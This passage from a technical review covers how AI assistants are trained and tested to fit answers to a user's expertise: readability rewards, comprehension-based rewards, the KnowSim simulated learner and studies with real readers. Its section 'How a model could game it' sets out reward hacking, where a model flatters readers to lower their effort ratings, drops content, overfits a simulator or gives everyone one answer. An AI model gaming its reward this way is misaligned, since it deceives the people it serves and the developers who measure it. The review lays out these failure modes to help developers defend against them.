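### Rewarding a target reading level

Reading level is the easiest property to train because a formula can score it. Tran, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ReadCtrl*, fine-tuned models on examples labelled with exact reading scores instead of broad categories such as "expert" and "layperson", and report that the results followed the requested level more closely. *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (2023) adds reinforcement learning, with a bell-shaped reward that is highest at the requested score and falls steeply on either side:

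reward = exp(−(score − target)² ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly the reward falls as an answer's grade moves away from the target. Suppose the target for a novice is grade 8 and σ is 2. Of the three ibuprofen answers, the novice version has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 8.2 and gets a reward of almost 1. The intermediate version, at grade 10.3, gets 0.52, and the expert version, at grade 13.7, gets 0.02.

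The ranking is right, but the reward is easy to exploit. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024) warns that a model trained only on such measures might learn to repeat a common word ("is is is"), so it penalises the model for writing too differently from how it did before. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) adds a check that the text keeps its meaning, so that the model can't make it easier by dropping content. Neither safeguard helps if the target is wrong. *RephQA* (2025), which trains models to answer health questions, rewards a reading grade close to 6 and a low share of professional terms. That would discourage a model from telling a novice that ibuprofen is an NSAID, even if it explained the term.

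### A reward for understanding

Shu and colleagues show that a developer can train a model on the decisions people make after reading an explanation. They collected 21,263 judgements from people who had read a post and a hint, and trained a small program to predict these judgements from the post and the hint. They then rewarded the model when the program predicted a correct decision. People judged 63.8% of posts correctly with the resulting hints, almost ten percentage points more than with hints from a model trained on preferences.

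The same idea suggests a reward for matching:

R = U − 0.5 × O − D

- U is the understanding gained. Readers answer six questions, one for each required fact, before and after reading the answer. "Would naproxen be safer?" is an example. U is the rise in the share they get right.
- O is overload. Readers rate the effort from 1 to 9, as the readers of *Othello* did, and the developer rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1.
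- D is the difference between paired prompts. The model answers the two dialect versions of wording A, the same readers read both answers, and D adds the gap in U to the gap in O.

The table gives scores for the plain and expert answers to wording A. All the numbers are invented, and the averages use the earlier estimates of 0.72 novice, 0.24 intermediate and 0.03 expert for the writer of wording A.

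| | Novice | Intermediate | Expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer, U | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Plain answer, O | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Expert answer, U | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Expert answer, O | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Suppose the model that writes the plain answer leaves out the need for kidney checks when the question is in African American English, which lowers U from 0.63 to 0.53. Then D is 0.10, and the reward is 0.63 − 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.39. The other model gives everyone the expert answer, so its D is zero and its reward is 0.24 − 0.35 = −0.11. Training would favour the plain answer, and would also favour restoring the missing fact, which would raise the reward by another 0.10. If the reader is certainly an expert, the expert answer has the higher reward, 0.05 compared with −0.10 for the plain one, leaving D aside.

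### How a model could game it

The overload term depends on readers' own ratings, so a model can raise its reward by flattering them. If "You clearly know your medicines" led novices to rate the effort at 0.10 instead of 0.30, the reward would rise by 0.5 × 0.72 × 0.20 ≈ 0.07 without any gain in understanding. Replacing the six questions with "Did you understand?" would let flattery raise the reward even more. Reading time and follow-up questions are harder to influence with flattery than ratings are.

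Cutting content also reduces overload. "Ask your pharmacist" takes no effort to read but teaches almost nothing. With a weight of 0.5 on overload, it would score lower than the plain answer, but with a weight of 2 it could score higher. A developer can prevent this by giving no reward to any answer that omits one of the six facts.

Training needs far more readings than real people can supply, so a simulator would have to replace most of the readers, and the model could learn to write answers that suit the simulator rather than real people. Suppose a simulated novice already knows what "renal" means, and so gains 0.70 from the expert answer with an overload of only 0.10. The expert answer's reward then rises from −0.11 to 0.51, beating the plain answer. Shu and colleagues found a similar gap when they replaced their human judges with a language model, which judged 76.4% of posts correctly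 with the original hints, while people managed 51.3%. Even their program trained on real decisions overestimated how well people would judge posts with help from the model trained against it, predicting 71.2% correct when people achieved 63.7%, though it did not overestimate the results for the other trained models they tested. A developer should therefore check progress with real readers, or at least with a second simulator that was not used in training.

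The easiest way for a model to bring D to zero is to give everyone the same answer. If D's weight were 6 instead of 1, giving everyone the expert answer would score as well as giving a good plain answer with one unfair omission. Above 6, it would score higher, even though it helps hardly anyone. The developer can counter this by adding a second set of pairs that differ in a fair cue, such as wording A with and without "I'm a hospital pharmacist", and reducing the reward when the two answers are the same.

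## Testing whether answers fit their users

A model trained to match its answers to its users can still misjudge a user's skill, miss the intended level, leave the reader no better informed, give some users fewer facts than others, or sound condescending. A developer should test for each failure separately, because fixing one can cause another. For example, shortening an answer to lower its reading level can remove a fact.

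| What to test | Common measure | How it misleads | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of skill | Share of users placed at the right level | Always answering "intermediate" can score 60% | F1 for each level, checked against a test in the subject |
| Control of level | Readability formula | It measures long words and sentences, not unfamiliar ideas | Readers or a model put the versions in order of difficulty |
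| Understanding | Satisfaction rating | People can like an answer they have misunderstood | Questions before and after reading |
| Equal accuracy | Average accuracy | It can hide a group that gets worse answers | Paired prompts |
| No condescension | A model as judge | The judge may not know who the reader is | Ratings from readers of known skill |

Existing benchmarks cover only parts of this list. EduAdapt and ELI-Why, for instance, specify the intended readers, so the model never has to work out who is asking.

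### Where the common measures mislead

Developers can mistake a stable estimate of skill for an accurate one. When Cao and Huang had a model take a majority vote over its repeated guesses at a user's level, agreement between runs rose to 85 out of 100. But the vote only selected the model's most common guess, which could still be wrong. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) compared seven models' estimates, based on people's message logs, with those people's self-ratings. The size of the error varied so much between people and subjects that the average is a poor guide to the error for any one user.

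Satisfaction and readability scores can both miss poor comprehension. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) compared human-written plain-language summaries of 50 scientific abstracts with summaries a language model had written in six styles. The 150 readers, none with medical training, rated the two kinds similarly for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness, but they answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. Three readability formulas had scored all six model-written styles as easier to read than the human summaries. The style intended to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

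Readers who rated a summary highly also tended to answer more questions about it correctly. Ratings of faithfulness and background information predicted correct answers slightly better than ratings of simplicity did. So even when ratings can't show which of two writers explains better, they may help identify individual readers who didn't understand.

*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found, as Cachola and colleagues had, that language models judge difficulty better than formulas do, with rank correlations up to 0.24 higher across five datasets. But a text judged to be clear may not teach anything. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), generated explanations that a model had rated highly gave learners no advantage over working alone, while short explanations by experts helped the learners who had started out stronger. The generated explanations were longer and better structured, and the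 model's rating criteria did not penalise complexity.

Judging tone is even harder, since the people who checked SpecEval's verdicts hardly agreed. Reading-level scores also don't detect bias inside a model that doesn't show in its answers, such as the racial gaps in Fuentes and Mueller's expertise score.

### KnowSim: a simulated user who learns

Testing readers before and after every answer is slow. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the readers with a simulator that tracks what a simulated user knows. A language model first breaks a question and its reference answer down into 10 to 30 concepts, each of which takes two to four sentences to explain. It then links each concept to the ones a reader must understand first to form a graph. The graph for one probability problem about coloured lamps has 14 concepts, and "total outcome count" depends on three of the others.

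For each concept, the simulated user is in one of four states: unaware (0), struggling (1), partial understanding (2) or knows well (3). The mix of starting states depends on the user's level, and more basic concepts get higher states.

| Level | Knows well | Partial | Struggling | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Advanced | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

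Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, writes the user's messages. Its instructions forbid it to bring up concepts the user is unaware of and tell it to make mistakes with those the user is struggling with. After each reply from the assistant, the same model labels every concept as well explained, shallowly treated or not mentioned. Fixed rules then update the record:

1. A good explanation moves a concept up one step. A shallow mention can only move it from unaware to struggling.
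2. A concept can't get ahead of its prerequisites. If the user only partly understands one of them, the concept stops at partial understanding. If the user is struggling with one or unaware of it, the concept stops at struggling.
3. Too many concepts at once slow learning. Each one mentioned adds to the user's load: 1.75 if the user is unaware of it, 1.00 if struggling, 0.70 if it is partly understood and 0.35 if well known. The user's own attempts to reason add more. Capacity is about 55% of the number of concepts.
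4. The user never forgets anything during a session.

When the load L exceeds the capacity τ, each step up shrinks to a fraction of its size:

fraction = 1 ÷ (1 + ((L − τ) ÷ τ)²)

The fraction carries over, so a second explanation can complete the step.

Suppose the ibuprofen question had an invented graph of 12 concepts, which gives a capacity of 7. A novice might be unaware of six, struggle with four, partly understand one and know one well. An expert answer that mentioned all 12 would have a load of 6 × 1.75 + 4 × 1.00 + 0.70 + 0.35 = 15.55, and each step would shrink to 0.40. A plain answer that mentioned four of the unknown concepts and two of those the novice struggles with would have a load of 9, and each step would shrink only to 0.92.

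A session ends when the user knows 80% of the concepts well, when the user has been overloaded or made no progress for several turns, or after 15 turns. KnowSim then calculates three scores:

- Knowledge gain is the total number of steps that the user has climbed.
- Delivery calibration combines two shares in the way F1 does: the share of explained concepts that the user absorbed, and the share of concepts within the user's reach that they absorbed. If the assistant explained eight concepts, four were within reach and the user absorbed two, the shares are 0.25 and 0.50 and the score is 0.33.
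- Cognitive overload is the load divided by the capacity, with a maximum of 1 per turn, averaged over the session.

Because the overload score uses a maximum, it can miss large differences in how much answers overload a user. Both ibuprofen answers would score 1, although the expert answer overloads the novice far more. An assistant can lower its score by spreading concepts over several turns, which is good teaching. But the writer of wording A may leave after one answer, so that answer has to contain all six facts.

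### Checking KnowSim against 705 real sessions

To check the simulator, Lee and colleagues collected KnowChat, a dataset of 705 sessions in which 235 people each talked to an assistant three times. They used a ten-question test to classify participants as novice, intermediate or advanced. People worked on competition maths problems in 372 sessions and asked about a professional field, such as education or psychology, in the other 333. Half of the study compared three ways of explaining, and the other half compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each session, people rated how well the explanations fit them, how overloaded they felt and the overall quality. Those doing maths also took a test before and after.

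In the maths sessions, people who gave higher ratings for quality tended to learn less (a correlation of −0.27). The correlation was also negative among novices (−0.21) and intermediates (−0.36), though only the one for intermediates was statistically significant, so advanced users, who rate sessions highly and have little left to learn, don't fully explain the pattern. Novices' ratings of how well the explanations fitted their level had a correlation of −0.32 with how much they learned. Perhaps an explanation feels right when it requires little new thinking. However, the gains were small, with no group averaging more than 17% of the possible gain, so the tests can't show much about any individual.

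The researchers then tested whether KnowSim ranks assistants as people do. For each user level and measure, they compared assistants in pairs and checked whether simulated and real users favoured the same one. They excluded 54 of the 126 possible comparisons because the real results barely differed. KnowSim agreed with people on 27 of the 37 remaining comparisons in maths (73%) and 26 of the 35 on professional questions (74%).

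Agreement was strongest for novices, at 13 of 13 in maths and 10 of 12 on professional questions. For intermediate users it was 80% on professional questions but 50% in maths, the same as chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who know more judge a session partly by things the simulator doesn't track, as well as by what they learned.

The 73% agreement is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.003 suggests, because the p-value assumes independent comparisons and the same sessions supply several measures. Simpler simulators also did nearly as well as KnowSim on overall quality, the only measure that all of them could produce. KnowSim agreed with people on 17 of 22 comparisons (77%), and a simulator with a fixed user profile agreed on 16 (73%). KnowSim's main advantage is that it can show which concepts a user failed to absorb and why.

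### Nine models and their opposite failures

Lee and colleagues next had simulated users at each level discuss 30 maths problems and 30 professional questions with nine models. The table shows the best model on each measure.

| Measure | Novice | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gain, in steps | DeepSeek V4 (15.5) | DeepSeek V4 and Qwen-3.6-35B (5.7) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.7) |
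| Cognitive overload (lower is better) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.875) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.750) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.866) |
| Delivery calibration | Gemini 3.1 Flash (0.093) | Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen-3.6-35B (0.128) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.122) |
| Quality, rated by a model (out of 10) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (8.39) | Claude Opus 4.7 (8.39) | Claude Opus 4.7 (8.30) |
| Average rank on all four | Three models tied (3.25) | Claude Opus 4.7 (2.50) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.75) |

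The best model depends on the user's level, as in an aptitude-treatment interaction. Novices learned the most from DeepSeek V4, but it overloaded them more than all but one other model. Gemini 3.1 Pro overloaded novices the least but ranked only sixth for how much they learned. A single average score would hide this trade-off.

The ranking for advanced users is the least reliable. These users start out knowing about 80% of the concepts well, and a session ends at that level, so they have almost nothing left to gain. All nine models scored between 0.3 and 0.7 of a step. Gemini 3 Flash also rated how well each concept had been explained, and its ratings may favor the style of other Gemini models. The change in the order matters more than the order itself, because the companies have since released stronger models.

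Because KnowSim tracks each concept, the researchers could sort 214,642 explanations by outcome. Of the explanations given to novices, 37% covered concepts whose prerequisites they lacked, 28% were lost because the user was overloaded, and only 11% moved the user up a step. For advanced users, 89% repeated something they already knew well, and 3% moved them up a step. For intermediates, 68% were repeats.

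The simulated users' starting points account for much of this. If an advanced user already knows 80% of the concepts, an assistant that picks concepts at random will explain a familiar one about 80% of the time. Even so, the two groups need opposite fixes. An assistant should give novices fewer ideas at a time, with the prerequisites first, and it should find out what advanced users are missing before it explains anything.

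### Three ways of explaining, tried on people

KnowChat used three strategies for explaining. With the adaptive strategy, the assistant re-estimated the user's level after every message, assumed the user was a novice when unsure, and gave novices one concept at a time in three or four sentences. With the comprehensive strategy, it covered the topic and related ideas in up to ten sentences, whatever the user's level. With the Socratic strategy, it asked one question or gave one hint at a time, and never gave the full answer even if the user asked for it.

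The best-ranked strategy changed with the user's level, and the simulator reproduced the change. But Lee and colleagues report people's results by level with the three strategies combined, so the paper doesn't show how much the adaptive strategy helped anyone. The combined results can be compared with the other half of the study, where the assistants had only a short instruction to adapt to what the student seemed to understand and to hold back the complete answer at first. The table shows people's ratings, out of 10, of how well the explanations fitted their level.

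| Users | Three detailed strategies | Short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, novice | 3.35 | 4.97 |
| Maths, intermediate | 4.82 | 5.67 |
| Maths, advanced | 5.87 | 6.53 |
| Professional questions, novice | 5.73 | 6.38 |
| Professional questions, intermediate | 5.69 | 6.52 |
| Professional questions, advanced | 5.78 | 6.82 |

All six groups rated the detailed strategies lower. Maths novices also needed 13.1 exchanges per session with them, compared with 7.9. The strict rules may have annoyed people, since both the adaptive and Socratic strategies overrode users' explicit requests. But the two halves of the study used different participants and partly different models, so the instructions may not be the cause of these differences.

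Low ratings don't prove that a strategy teaches badly. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners with little prior knowledge corrected their mistakes with a Socratic tutor. The researchers had predicted that the tutoring would take longer and teach no more. It did take longer, but the learners learned more, were more interested and felt less frustrated. Explaining the right answer did not reliably teach more than showing it, although learners rated explanations as more effective. These results support Socratic answers mainly for users who want to learn, not for someone who just wants help with a headache.

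### What a simulated user cannot show

Simulated users communicate too well to stand in for real users in tests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Three models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the written scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who looked for help in their usual way.

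In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but many users left it out of their final answers. An assistant can therefore fail its users even when its answers look correct on their own.

When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with simulated patients, 60.7% of the simulated patients named a relevant condition. The simulated patients also varied less than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right thing to do or all ten chose wrongly. How well simulated patients identified conditions in a scenario did not predict how well real people would.

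*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, too uniform in style and too generous in their feedback. Real novices get frustrated, and some give up without asking what an unfamiliar word such as "renal" means.

Simulated users are especially weak for testing fairness. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. The simulators were worst as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A developer who tests an assistant only on simulated users could miss dialect bias.

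Simulators can also exaggerate the value of matching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, warns that a simulated student built from a profile can respond unrealistically well to a tutor that adapts to that profile. The risk grows when the same simulator both trains and tests the tutor. KnowSim's simulated users are also unrealistically thorough. They engage with 71–78% of the concepts in a maths problem, while real people engage with 48–56% because they skip ideas that don't interest them.

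### What tests of real readers add

The largest test of comprehension found a modest benefit from simpler text. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts or versions simplified by Google's Gemini. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals. For biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 points. The overall gain was about the same when readers could not look back at the text, so simplification did more than make answers easier to find.

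The researchers found three problems with this kind of test in their pilot studies. Long texts turned the test into a search for the right passage. Paid participants often wrote answers too short to show what they had understood. People with expertise in the subject could answer from memory, so the researchers excluded them from the main study.

That last choice makes sense for a study of simplification, but it means the study can't show whether simpler text slows experts down. Guo and colleagues also left out people with medical training. To test matching, a developer has to give both kinds of answer to both experts and non-experts, and check that each group does best with the answer written for it.

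### A test plan

The order below runs the cheap tests first, so a developer can fix obvious faults before recruiting readers.

1. Check the facts. Ask the bare ibuprofen question many times and count how many of the six required facts each answer contains. Guidroz and colleagues used a model to compare texts claim by claim, with 4 penalty points for an invented fact, 2 for a missing claim and 1 for lost detail. A similar check would work here.
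2. Check the skill estimate. Collect messages from people who have taken a short test on medicines, and calculate F1 for each level. Compare the result with random guessing and with always choosing the most common level.
3. Check the control of level. Ask for a novice, an intermediate and an expert answer, remove the labels, and have readers put them in order. Count the facts again.
4. Run paired prompts to find cues that change answers when they shouldn't, or fail to change them when they should.
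5. Run simulated users, preferably from two different simulators, to find out where novices get stuck. Treat small differences between models as noise.
6. Test real readers. Recruit novices and experts using the test from step 2, and give each person a plain or an expert answer at random. Ask multiple-choice questions about the six facts before and after, time the reading, and ask what the person would do next. Novices should learn more from the plain answer, and experts should do at least as well with the expert answer in less time.
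7. Ask the same readers whether the answer talked down to them. This question comes last so that it can't affect how carefully they read.

The paired prompts for step 4 should cover fair cues as well as unfair ones, as in training.

| First prompt | Second prompt | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A, with "my back is always hurting" | Wording A, with "my back be hurtin" | Nothing |
| Wording A | Wording A, with "I left school at fifteen" | Nothing |
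| Wording A | Wording A, with "I'm a hospital pharmacist" | Terms and detail, but not the facts |
| Wording A | Wording A, with "I'm 74" | Firmer advice, at the same level |
| "I'm sure ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril" | "I'm a nurse, and I'm sure ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril" | Terms, but not the plainness of the correction |

### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to know whether answers to questions in African American English omit a required fact more often than answers to the same questions in standard English. In 4% of the pairs of answers, only the dialect answer omits a required fact, and in 2% only the standard answer does (invented figures). In the other 94%, both answers omit one or neither does. These pairs don't show which version gets worse answers, so the usual test, McNemar's, excludes them.

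Call the two shares p = 0.04 and q = 0.02. The number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 × √(p + q) + 0.84 × √(p + q − (p − q)²))² ÷ (p − q)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The two terms in the bracket are about 0.480 and 0.205. Squaring their sum gives 0.470, and dividing that by 0.0004 gives about 1,175 pairs. Of these pairs, about 47 would favour the standard version and about 24 the dialect version.

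Asking each question in both dialect and standard English makes the test much smaller. Suppose only the dialect answer omits a fact in 4% of pairs, only the standard English answer does in 2%, and both do in 6%. The overall omission rates are then 10% for dialect and 8% for standard English. Detecting that difference with two unrelated sets of questions would take about 3,200 answers on each side.

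The 1,175 pairs should come from 1,175 different questions, because repeating one question about ibuprofen would reveal a bias only on that question. Testing five cues gives five chances of a false alarm. If the developer compensates by lowering the significance threshold for each cue from 5% to 1%, each cue needs about 1,750 pairs. A test of this size would still miss a real difference of two points one time in five, so a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the model treats both groups equally.
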